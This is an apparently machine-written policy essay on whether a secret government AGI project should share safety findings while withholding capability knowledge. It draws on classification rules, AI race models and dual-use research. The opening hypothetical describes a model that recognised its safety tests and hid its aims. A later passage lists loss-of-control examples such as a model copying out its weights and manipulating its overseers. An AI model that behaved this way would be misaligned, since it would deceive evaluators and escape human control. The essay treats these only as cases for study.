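# Releasing Safety Findings from a Secret State AGI Project While Withholding Capabilities

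## What would be released, what withheld, and to whom

A state AGI project is a government-run or government-controlled effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds the best humans at all cognitive tasks. A government might keep such a project secret, as it does weapons programmes. It could still publish or privately share what the project learned about keeping powerful AI safe, while withholding what it learned about making AI powerful. Governments have tried similar splits in cryptography, nuclear engineering and biology, with mixed results.

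In a hypothetical case, a secret project trains a new model, which passes its safety tests. A few weeks later, a small team examines the model's internal activity during those tests and finds that the model had recognised them as tests and hidden its aims. The team traces this behaviour to a training technique that several private companies also use. What should the project disclose, and to whom?

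The obvious reason to warn the companies is that their models may have the same fault and may be passing the same tests. But a warning they could act on would have to describe the technique and the tests, and a careful reader could estimate from that how strong the project's model is. If the government has never admitted that the project exists, even a vague warning reveals its existence.

### Alignment, capabilities and loss of control

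Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks what a US government project would need to run safely, and treats alignment as an unsolved research problem. She quotes the AI company Anthropic's view that building safe advanced AI could be anything from very easy to impossible, and she wants a project to make finding out how hard it is a central priority. So one of the most valuable findings a secret project could release might be that alignment is not on track to be solved.

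Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. In Hastings-Woodhouse's examples, a model copies its own weights (the learned numbers that make it up) out of its developer's computers, speeds up AI research until people can no longer follow it, or manipulates the people overseeing it. She points out that this could begin during training or while the developer is using the model only in-house. Nobody outside a secret project would see either stage.

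The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a roundtable with about 80 participants at the US Capitol. Participants worried about sustained patterns of AI behaviour that operators would struggle to detect, interrupt or reverse, and thought the danger greater where computing facilities are opaque and hard to audit. A secret government data centre would be extremely opaque to outsiders. Participants also found the term AGI imprecise and preferred to discuss particular abilities, such as automating AI research. The exact threshold for AGI may not matter much for questions of secrecy, because a government would presumably make its project secret long before anyone agreed that the system had reached it.

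Capabilities are what a system can do. A capability finding is a result that helps someone build a more powerful system, for example a cheaper way to train one. Capability uplift is any gain in power, intended or not, that a released finding gives its recipient. Most of the difficulty in deciding what to release comes from safety findings that also give uplift.

### Three kinds of finding, three audiences

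A safety finding is any result about making or keeping an AI system safe. The made-up case produces three kinds:

- An alignment method is a technique for making a system pursue what its developers intend, or for checking that it does. Here that means the way of reading internal activity that exposed the concealment, plus any change in training that cures it.
- A safety evaluation is a test of what dangerous things a system can do or tends to do. Here it covers the original tests, the scores, and the awkward discovery that the scores meant very little.
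- An incident lesson is what people learned about the cause and prevention of a failure or near miss: how a model with hidden aims got through, and how long staff relied on it before anyone noticed.

The project could share its findings with three audiences: the public, including scientists who work in the open; cleared advisers, who are outside scientists with security clearances; and rival states, which for an American project means China above all. The problems depend on both the finding and the audience.

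| | Public and open science | Cleared outsiders | Rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment method | Every developer can use it, including ones the government would rather slow down | They can check it but cannot build on it in open research | The rival gets a safer system, perhaps a stronger one, and may suspect a trap |
| Safety evaluation | Scores hint at the model's strength, and published test questions find their way into later training data | They need access to the model itself, and can give the public little more than a verdict | Scores show the rival how far ahead or behind it is |
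| Incident lesson | The useful details identify the system, and the harmless version teaches little | They hear only about the incidents that the project chooses to report | A warning about a shared danger also exposes a weakness that the rival could exploit |

Rival states read whatever the project publishes, so publishing a finding carries most of the risks of telling a rival, plus the risk that criminals and careless companies read it too. If the project instead told a rival privately, officials in Beijing would know about a danger that American companies and voters did not.

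Suppose the project wants to release the finding that its model hid its aims in 40 out of 100 tests. This is also a clue to the model's capabilities, because a model has to be fairly capable to recognise a test and behave accordingly. A full account would reveal more, because a good evaluation relies on elicitation, the techniques that draw the best performance out of a model during a test, and others could use those techniques to improve performance for other purposes. The project could avoid these disclosures by showing the result only to cleared advisers, but the public would then learn only whether the advisers were satisfied and would have no way to check their judgment.

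An alignment method is easier to believe because companies can try it on their own models and see whether it exposes hidden aims, without having to trust the project. The worry is that making a model do what its developers want will often also make it a better product or a better weapon, and recipients get that benefit whether or not they care about safety.

Lessons from incidents tend to lose detail before they reach the public. "Check whether your model can recognise a test" is harmless advice, but most researchers in the field already know it. A useful version would name the training technique, the point at which the model began recognising tests, and the warning sign that staff missed. Those details would also describe the secret system and embarrass the officials who would have to approve the release.

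A cautious project will want to start with the narrowest audience, which seems reasonable because it can tell more people later but can't take back what it has already shared. Waiting can do harm, though, if companies are meanwhile training the same fault into models that millions of people use.

### How US secrecy works

The American classification system ranks secrets by the harm that disclosure would do. Under President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526, officials may mark information Confidential if they can reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they can expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they can expect exceptionally grave damage.

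A security clearance, normally granted after a background investigation, makes someone eligible to see information up to a given level. To see a particular document, they also need what officials call need-to-know, which means that someone authorised to hold the information has judged that they require it for government work. The most sensitive programmes also divide their work into compartments, each with its own list of people allowed access.

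The AI Frontiers article *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* sketches a compartmented AI project, with sealed buildings, computers with no connection to outside networks, and few people with access to more than one working area. Compartments meant to stop spies also keep colleagues from talking to each other about their work. In the hypothetical case, the team that discovered the concealment might not be allowed to share the finding with a nearby team training the next model in the same way.

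It is less clear how much of a project would have to work under such restrictions. Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on protecting AI models, told AI Frontiers that most work in an AI laboratory does not require direct access to the weights of the full frontier model, and that the strictest protections would apply only to small groups. If he is right, a government could guard the weights tightly and still let many safety researchers work under looser rules, though it might not choose to.

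For safety findings, the most important distinction in the system is between original and derivative classification. Original classification is the first decision that a fact is secret, and only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with specific authority can make it. Derivative classification applies that decision to new documents, and anyone with the right clearance may have to do it. They usually use a classification guide, an official list of which facts about a programme are secret and at what level.

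Suppose that early in the project an authorised official decides that "test results for project models" are Secret, and the decision goes into the guide. The official is probably thinking of scores that would show a rival how strong the models are. Two years later an engineer writes a memo on the hidden aims and marks it Secret because it contains test results for a project model. No one has weighed the value of warning other developers against the risk of telling rivals. The engineer can challenge the marking but cannot remove it.

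The government can classify information that it owns, that it controls, or that others produce for it, but a company's independent research generally belongs to the company. If a company worked for the project under contract and also sold commercial models, its scientists might find the same fault in both and be free to publish only what they found in the commercial models. They would have to write it up very carefully.

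### Whether a state AGI project exists

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have declared a secret AGI project. This is weak evidence that none exists, since governments don't declare secret projects. Still, the public record shows how far things have moved and in which direction.

The best-known call for a state AGI project came in November 2024, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The Commission is an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, and its 12 members approved the report unanimously. Its first key recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems that are as good as or better than humans in all cognitive domains, but added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a different standard.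 It asked for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for a "DX rating", the highest priority the Defense Department can use to have its orders filled ahead of a supplier's other orders. The recommendation has no provisions on secrecy or safety research.

Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. Despite the project's name, the Commission did not have a new Los Alamos in mind. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that under the Defense Production Act the government might compel companies to accept contracts, and might also take control of so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. That would come close to nationalisation without the government buying any shares, though she notes that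 its feasibility is contested. A state AGI project could therefore develop gradually inside existing companies, with the same staff.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is the programme people most often mistake for a secret state AGI project. The executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its stated purpose is to apply AI to scientific discovery. It directs the Energy Department to build a computing platform, train scientific models on federal data and create AI agents that can test hypotheses. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the official goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade.

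The projects fit that description. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 in the first year, and the newest include a simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures and software to run particle accelerators. Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026) puts federal commitments at more than $5 billion across about 15 agencies. Companies have pledged another $2.5 billion, partly as access to their models, which suggests the government is largely borrowing frontier AI from the private sector. The mission's director says a lack of money is limiting it. Some of the work may be secret, since the order requires compliance with classification rules, but the mission is mostly a public science programme.

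In a federal document, including the title of that Energy Department announcement, "super intelligence" may refer to any artificial intelligence, such as a model that designs enzymes. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order that replaces the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. The "Super Intelligence Force" is to coordinate the federal government's efforts and is not a laboratory, according to Trump's announcement in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026).

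Washington has been tightening its control over private developers in 2026, starting with a June executive order that sought early access to their best models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It also describes three bills in Congress that would let a regulator block dangerous models, and says that one of the bills would place government evaluators inside the companies. All of these measures assume that companies will keep building the models. They also give the government more knowledge of the companies' work, and more leverage over it, than it had two years ago.

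People are now also debating nationalisation. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argued against state control in June, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) attacked Republicans in July over federal stakes in private companies, and Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argued for public ownership in October. These are opinion pieces, and a government stake in a company is very different from a secret laboratory. Speakers at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable in September 2025 thought China's strategy put more weight on spreading AI through existing industries than on a race to AGI.

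A fully secret project would also be hard to staff. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China, which would make background checks slow and sometimes impossible. It also quotes the policy researcher Dean Ball's view that top engineers would rather join a startup than move to rural North Dakota. These problems make a sealed desert town look unlikely. A classified programme inside or alongside existing companies seems much more plausible, although Hastings-Woodhouse says experts disagree about how likely any centralised project is.

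The image of a secret desert town recurs because people compare AI to nuclear weapons. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) collects this remark and several like it. Gibbons thinks the comparison is misdirecting policy, though she grants that it usefully reminds people how dangerous it is to leave enormous decisions to single individuals. A nuclear weapon does its harm when a leader launches it, whereas much of the harm from AI comes after a developer releases a model and strangers misuse it. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable also repeatedly expressed scepticism about a "Manhattan Project for AI".

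The Manhattan Project analogy fails in another way for safety findings. In 1943 no private company was building its own atomic bomb, so hardly anyone outside the project could have used a safety lesson from Los Alamos. During a secret AGI project, other developers would be working on very similar systems with very similar faults. The project's safety findings would therefore be far more useful to outsiders than the Manhattan Project's were, and any capability findings that leaked with them would be more useful too.

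## The argument for releasing safety findings, premise by premise

The case for release rests mostly on self-interest. If an AI system that escapes its operators in one country can harm every other country, a government has a reason to help even its rivals keep their systems under control. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, makes this case most directly. It argues that states should publish their alignment methods in full, including training procedures and evaluation benchmarks, while keeping their capabilities secret. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reaches a related conclusion, though he worries mainly about how few people would judge whether a secret system was safe.

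Neither essay numbers its premises, but together they need something like these five:

1. If anyone loses control of a very powerful AI system, everyone suffers.
2. Developers who use the finding are less likely to lose control.
3. Rival developers would use it.
4. It would give them little capability uplift.
5. Scrutiny by outsiders would improve it.

Premises 1 to 4 support sharing the findings with rivals. Premise 5 could justify sharing them with scientists at home even if no rival read them.

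### Would rivals become safer?

Premise 1 seems right for the worst failures. A system that can copy itself between computers and hide from its operators won't stay in one country. But many failures would mainly hurt the state that had them. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) mention the US military's rapid switch from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. Germany had no reason to help prevent those accidents. Likewise, an official in Washington could welcome the news that a Chinese military AI had wrecked China's own supply system. So the premise covers findings about large-scale loss of control, but not findings that would only make a rival's weapons more reliable.

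Premise 2 requires the finding to be true and to carry over to systems that its discoverers never tested. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result of a secret project is a superhuman system that is misaligned while the small group in charge believes it is aligned. If he is right, some of the project's safety findings will be wrong, and publishing them could give false confidence to every company that relies on them. That risk is a good reason to publish enough detail for others to test the findings, but not to keep them secret, since the project itself would still be relying on the same mistakes.

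Rivals may also have the finding and not use it. They might suspect a trap, or the method might take too long. If fixing a model that hides its aims takes two extra months of training, a developer that is already behind may decide that it can't spare the time. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence for this. Participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who had fallen behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. They also responded to what their opponent had done before. People's behaviour in a game is weak evidence of what a government would do, but the result makes premise 3 look doubtful for methods that take a lot of time or effort to adopt. The premise is much more plausible for methods that take very little.

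### What would rivals gain?

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* makes its boldest claim about uplift, arguing that publishing alignment methods "costs nothing strategically" because they only help a developer avoid losing control. If the United States discovered a better way to detect deceptive outputs, classifying it would give the country a temporary edge in safety while its adversaries carried on with worse methods. Publishing it would reduce everyone's risk, and the United States would keep its lead in capabilities. The essay describes this as giving up one second of lead time to move the doomsday clock back ten minutes.

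The obvious counterexample is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and makes it both better behaved and more useful. The essay concedes this but argues that methods lie on a spectrum. It counts interpretability tools (which read a model's internal activity), benchmarks, monitoring systems and the results of adversarial testing as mostly alignment. For mixed methods, it argues that a government can try to redact the details that matter for capabilities and should accept a small downside where it can't. That position is sensible, but it abandons the claim that release has no downside. Someone has to estimate the downside for each method, and how well safety and capabilities can be separated in real methods is an empirical question. Redaction also makes a finding harder to reproduce, as the essay admits, and outsiders need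 to reproduce a method before they can improve it.

The essay underrates another kind of gain, which is that an alignment method would make a dictator's AI system more obedient and so could make repression easier. The essay itself warns that AI could free dictators from their dependence on soldiers and police, who have families and moral limits.

Kokotajlo would release far more than methods. He suggests that once a company's models reach certain benchmark scores, it should post its best internal results, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it is still using internally, and publish a safety case explaining why it believes it isn't endangering the public. His proposals are for companies, though he expects the White House to be involved, and they could also apply to a state project.

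Commenters on the forum copy of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* object that this much transparency would speed up other developers. One commenter expects it to point competitors towards the right research directions and help them raise very large investments. Competitors could also train their own models on the outputs of the leader's model, a technique called distillation. The same commenter worries about misuse, and notes that AI companies don't share models without safety restrictions even with academics. Another replies that automated monitoring and a limited pool of researchers would deal with much of the misuse. That seems right about misuse, but monitoring doesn't stop competitors from learning which lines of research worked.

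Kokotajlo answers in the essay's footnotes that the most important rival will find out anyway. The Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He expects spying and hacking to give the Chinese Communist Party most of what a safety case or a list of capabilities would reveal, and he thinks much of the rest, such as the arguments in a safety case, wouldn't help China race faster. He also expects project leaders to exaggerate the downsides of openness.

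This answer is weaker than it looks. A commenter points out that American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos, so publication could still speed up the leader's domestic competitors. And if Chinese spies already have a safety finding, publishing it won't make Chinese systems any safer. Spying reduces the harm and the benefit of telling China by about the same amount. Publication would then mostly help those without spies, such as academics, smaller companies and the public. That is still a large benefit, but it belongs under premise 5.

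### Who checks the project's judgment?

Kokotajlo predicts that in a secret project, only a few dozen people would be assigned to work out whether the latest systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to dismiss. He compares this to how the Manhattan Project handled the worry that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The physicists did calculations, argued for a while and concluded that the test was safe. He expects an AGI project to have arguments with similar stakes, but with fewer calculations and more speculation. He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem.

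He used to believe the opposite, because he thought openness would bring on an intense race, won by someone who cut corners on safety or used AI to seize power. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. He also now takes concentration of power more seriously, and expects that even well-meaning people in charge of such a system would be tempted to abuse their position. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes the same tension, in which some risks are a reason to restrict information about AI research, while concentrated power is a reason for more transparency about what governments and laboratories do internally. It says neither extreme is likely to work well.

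The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated two dangers in a 2017 paper on openness. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) summarises them as the control problem, where an AI system has the wrong objectives, and the political problem, where people use AI to harm others. Bostrom also warned that competitive pressure could lead companies or states to close off development entirely, which would prevent proper oversight. Secrecy can therefore result from the race itself, and officials who say that security requires it may be right about their own incentives and still leave everyone worse off.

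Reading a finding is much less useful than testing it, which is a problem for premise 5. Kokotajlo's ten thousand researchers would have access to the models themselves, which is what a secret project is least likely to give them. With only a redacted paper, they could check its reasoning but might be unable to tell whether its results were real. Outsiders can test alignment methods themselves, but releasing any other kind of finding on its own would get the project much less scrutiny than Kokotajlo has in mind.

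### What rivals learn about each other

Even if all five premises are true, release could still make a catastrophe more likely. The argument assumes that developers will use the new finding and otherwise behave as before. Game theorists have modelled what happens when developers also change their behaviour in other ways.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI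 works. Here e is the enmity between teams, which ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by an amount Δ:

- If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard.
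- If the laggard lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s.
- The laggard therefore holds back only if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which means that s can be no higher than Δ/e.

The leader can't be safer than that without prompting the laggard to try to overtake it. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.6, the highest safety level it can choose is 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.15 and the same enmity, the chance rises to 75%.

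So rivals who know they are close will take great risks. With two teams, enmity of 1 and μ of 2, the paper's formulas give a 42% chance of disaster when everyone's capability is public and 33% when each team knows only its own. If the teams don't know even their own capabilities, the chance is zero. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning true information that makes people worse off. More information doesn't always raise the risk, even in their own model. With enmity and μ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private knowledge.

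The main hazard for a secret project is releasing evaluation scores, which reveal far more about its position in the race than an alignment method would.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager think it is unrealistic that the team with the higher score always wins in the 2013 model, however small its lead, so they add luck. In their version, a state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × gap)), where the gap is its lead in performance and m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, the stronger state wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50.

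When m is high, a state can make victory nearly certain by giving up a little safety, and public information is more dangerous than private information. When m is lower, a state gains less by giving up safety. States that discover they are far apart also compete less, and as m falls, this benefit comes to outweigh the danger from states that discover they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information becomes less dangerous than private information once m falls below 6. Nobody knows what m would be for AGI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states probably believe m is high if they expect rapid progress or feel sure of the main technical facts. Many people in AI also expect rapid progress or feel sure of those facts.

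Their historical cases also suggest that accurate information about a rival can either slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American officials believed that they were far behind and built quickly, and by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of that buildup. But the launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, was accurate information, and it led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite programme he had treated as a low priority. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. Still, Kokotajlo's claim that rivals will race flat out regardless seems a bit too confident, since the United States sped up both times after its beliefs about its rival changed.

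### When a safety finding removes restraint

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure makes risk-taking less dangerous. It is the most serious objection to releasing alignment methods, because it applies even to a method that gives no capability uplift and reveals nothing about the project's strength.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, two states progress through three levels of knowledge about a technology. At any point a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a greater risk of an accident that would hurt its rival as well. At the top level of knowledge the technology is perfectly safe, so each state would like to wait until it gets there, but its rival might win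 in the meantime.

In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low and one state starts ahead. What the states do depends on how likely the most powerful version is to cause a disaster each time someone deploys it:

- Above about 20%, neither state deploys its most powerful version until one of them has mastered the technology.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits, but both states deploy their most powerful versions if it catches up.
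- Below about 17%, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage.

A safety finding that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore end all restraint and raise the chance that the race ended in disaster. These are best-case figures, calculated on the assumption that the states settle into the least dangerous pattern of behaviour available to them. The exact thresholds mean little, since no real government could tell a 16% risk from a 21% risk. The more believable general lesson is that sharing safety knowledge raises total risk when the recipients were holding back out of fear and the finding removes that fear but not most of the danger.

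Sharing a safety finding is more likely to help when the rivals are bitter enemies, because they are more likely to be deploying their most powerful systems already, which leaves less restraint for the finding to remove. If Kokotajlo is right that everyone is racing as fast as they can, risk compensation is a weak objection to release. It is a much stronger objection if a rival such as China is holding back a system because its own engineers don't trust it.

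Uplift can also either lower or raise total risk. A laggard that is capable, hostile and frustrated may gamble on a technology it barely understands, and total risk then falls if it catches up. But if a laggard is too far behind to have much chance, it will tend to hold back, and uplift could tempt it to start gambling. To use this result, a project would have to know which kind of rival it faced, and its intelligence agencies might well get that wrong.

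Stafford and colleagues suggest that it is sometimes better to wait until safety research can reduce the danger substantially, or to work on making a weaker system safe so that states choose it over the riskier one. They don't conclude that governments should keep safety research secret. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces a tool for exploring such models, likewise says that safety research is plausibly extremely important but may not be enough without a strategy for deploying and governing it.

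One such strategy is to ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. This would address risk compensation directly, because the recipient would be promising restraint. When the rewards for winning are high, though, the pact works only for certain gaps between leader and laggard. A government can't make this kind of bargain with a finding it has already published.

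### A worked example

Invented numbers can show how much each effect matters. Suppose that under secrecy the leader has a 0.7 chance of winning the race and its rival has 0.3. The chance of catastrophe is 0.10 if the leader wins and 0.30 if the rival wins. The total risk is then 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.16.

The leader then releases an alignment method. It cuts the rival's risk to 0.20, but it also makes the rival somewhat more capable, which raises its chance of winning to 0.33.

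| | Leader wins | Risk if leader wins | Rival wins | Risk if rival wins | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.160 |
| Release, rival stays as cautious as before | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.133 |
| Release, rival takes more risk | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.166 |

If the rival stays cautious, release is clearly better, and the uplift does little harm. The rival's chance of winning would have to double, from 0.3 to 0.6, before the total risk rose back to 0.16.

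Behaviour matters much more. If the rival responds to the safer method by moving faster, and its risk climbs back to 0.30, the total is 0.166 and secrecy would have been slightly better. The benefit disappears once the rival's risk passes about 0.28. The leader can also erase the benefit by cutting corners when it sees its lead shrinking. Even if the rival uses the safer method without speeding up, the benefit is gone if the leader's own risk rises from 0.10 to just over 0.14.

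The calculation so far counts only the harm from a catastrophe, but a government would also strongly want to avoid losing to a rival. Let v be the harm to the leader if a rival wins, on a scale where the harm from a catastrophe is 1. If the rival stays cautious, the leader's expected harm is 0.16 + 0.3v under secrecy and 0.133 + 0.33v under release. The two are equal at v = 0.9, so a government would prefer secrecy only if it thought losing was more than nine tenths as bad as a catastrophe.

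This calculation makes release look more attractive to the leader than it should, because it counts a rival's win as a loss even when the win ends in catastrophe, and a government that has suffered a catastrophe will hardly care who won. Armstrong and colleagues count enmity only when the rival's AI works. The chance that a rival wins with an AI that works rises from 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 under secrecy to 0.33 × 0.8 = 0.264 under release, so the break-even value of v falls to 0.027/0.054, or 0.5. Many officials might think that losing an AGI race to China would be more than half as bad as a catastrophe, and they would keep this method secret even though releasing it would make the world safer.

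With no uplift, the break-even value would be 1, and release would be worthwhile for any government that would rather lose than suffer a catastrophe. So a small uplift that barely affects the world's total risk can determine whether a government is willing to release the finding.

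## Whether safety knowledge can be separated from capability knowledge

Since a small capability uplift can decide whether a government will share a safety finding, it matters how much uplift real findings give. People disagree about this partly because they use three different tests of what a safety finding is:

- Purpose: were the researchers trying to make AI safer?
- Content: does the result describe how to prevent or detect harm?
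- Effect: what can a recipient build with it that they couldn't build before?

Purpose is the easiest criterion to apply and the least useful. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, complain that people often call work "safety research" because a safety team or a famous safety researcher released it, even if others could have presented it as an ordinary capabilities paper.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers a way to judge content by distinguishing mainstream AI research, which shows what a system can do, from alignment research, which has to show what a system can't be made to do, even by someone trying hard. For alignment research, the 0.1% of cases in which a safeguard failed are therefore more informative than the 99.9% in which it held. But a list of failures is also useful to an attacker, which is why the designers of a 1970s cipher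 kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis, the attack they had built it to resist.

A government deciding what to release should care most about effect, which is also the hardest to measure.

The tests give different results for scalable oversight, which is research on supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. Its purpose is clearly safety. But researchers often try out their methods on sets of hard questions, such as graduate-level science problems, and count a method as a success if it produces more correct answers. Ren and colleagues note that people increasingly use the term for step-by-step feedback that improves a model's mathematics. The content can be described as a way to check difficult work or as a way to get difficult answers right, and the effect is a more capable model. A project that sorted its findings by purpose would publish such a method and help its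 rivals build models that are better at mathematics.

### How each kind of work leaks

Training on human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example, though an old one. Developers train a second model to predict how people would rank the first model's answers, then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3, its main language model at the time, to make it act as users intended. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. They preferred the full-sized model with the same training to the original about 85% of the time.

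Raters judged how well the small model answered the kinds of request that OpenAI's customers sent, and it still lacked some of the knowledge of a model more than 100 times its size. But answering those requests well is most of what a customer pays for, so a rival with a good model that hadn't yet been trained with this method could have gained a great deal from the paper. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) calls such side effects "capability externalities" and uses this method as its example.

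Interpretability research may help someone design a better network by showing why an existing one works, even though it looks safer to release because it describes a model without changing it. For example, H3 is a 2022 alternative to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Its designers tested their ideas on tasks drawn from interpretability research into how transformers continue a pattern they have seen before.

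*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied individual neurons in language models. According to the summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. This leaves safety researchers far less activity to explain, but an engineer might also infer that much of the computation is unnecessary. The result doesn't show how to avoid that computation, because a model normally has to compute an activation before anyone can tell that it is weak, but a rival would know where to look for a way.

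Research aimed at capability can also help safety. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata re-examined an old image-recognition network in which people could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer. Engineers have since changed the architecture of such networks to help their deep layers learn. With those changes, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If a secret project discovered a change like this, its best advice on making models interpretable would also help others build better ones. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This suggests that a leading developer finds the work valuable, but it doesn't show whether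 the value lies in safety or capability.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely. It now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding its causes (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Such work probably gives less capability uplift, because explaining why one model broke a rule helps a designer less than a general theory of networks would. But one of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A company can say this about a model it has already announced, but a secret project that gave the same reason would disclose a capability.

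Evaluations reveal capability knowledge through their elicitation methods, which can include rewriting the instructions, supplying tools and worked examples, allowing many attempts or giving the model some extra training. In a modest case from OpenAI's 2022 experiment, adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the original GPT-3's win rate against its full-sized trained version from about 15% to about 29%, without any change to the model.

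*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, proposes that researchers always report which version of a model they used and how they elicited its performance. This is good advice, because a score means little without those details. Good scientific practice therefore requires evaluators to publish the part of an evaluation that gives the most uplift.

An evaluation also gives developers a target. Ren and colleagues describe a benchmark as an implicit competition, and a company that receives a good test of some ability can keep training until its model passes. This applies to dangerous abilities too. The WMDP benchmark tests knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and a low score is the safe result. Someone who wanted a dangerous model could use the same questions and aim for a high score.

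Monitoring means watching a model at work and flagging bad behaviour. A monitor can make a model usable without making it more intelligent. Bucknall and colleagues warn that others could repurpose safety advances to make a system more suitable for deployment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the related point that alignment problems may hold back capability, because people can't make good use of an uncontrollable system for automated research. A rival that didn't trust its best model with its own code might start to once it had a good monitor. If the monitor can distinguish good work from bad, the rival can also use it to grade the model's work during training.

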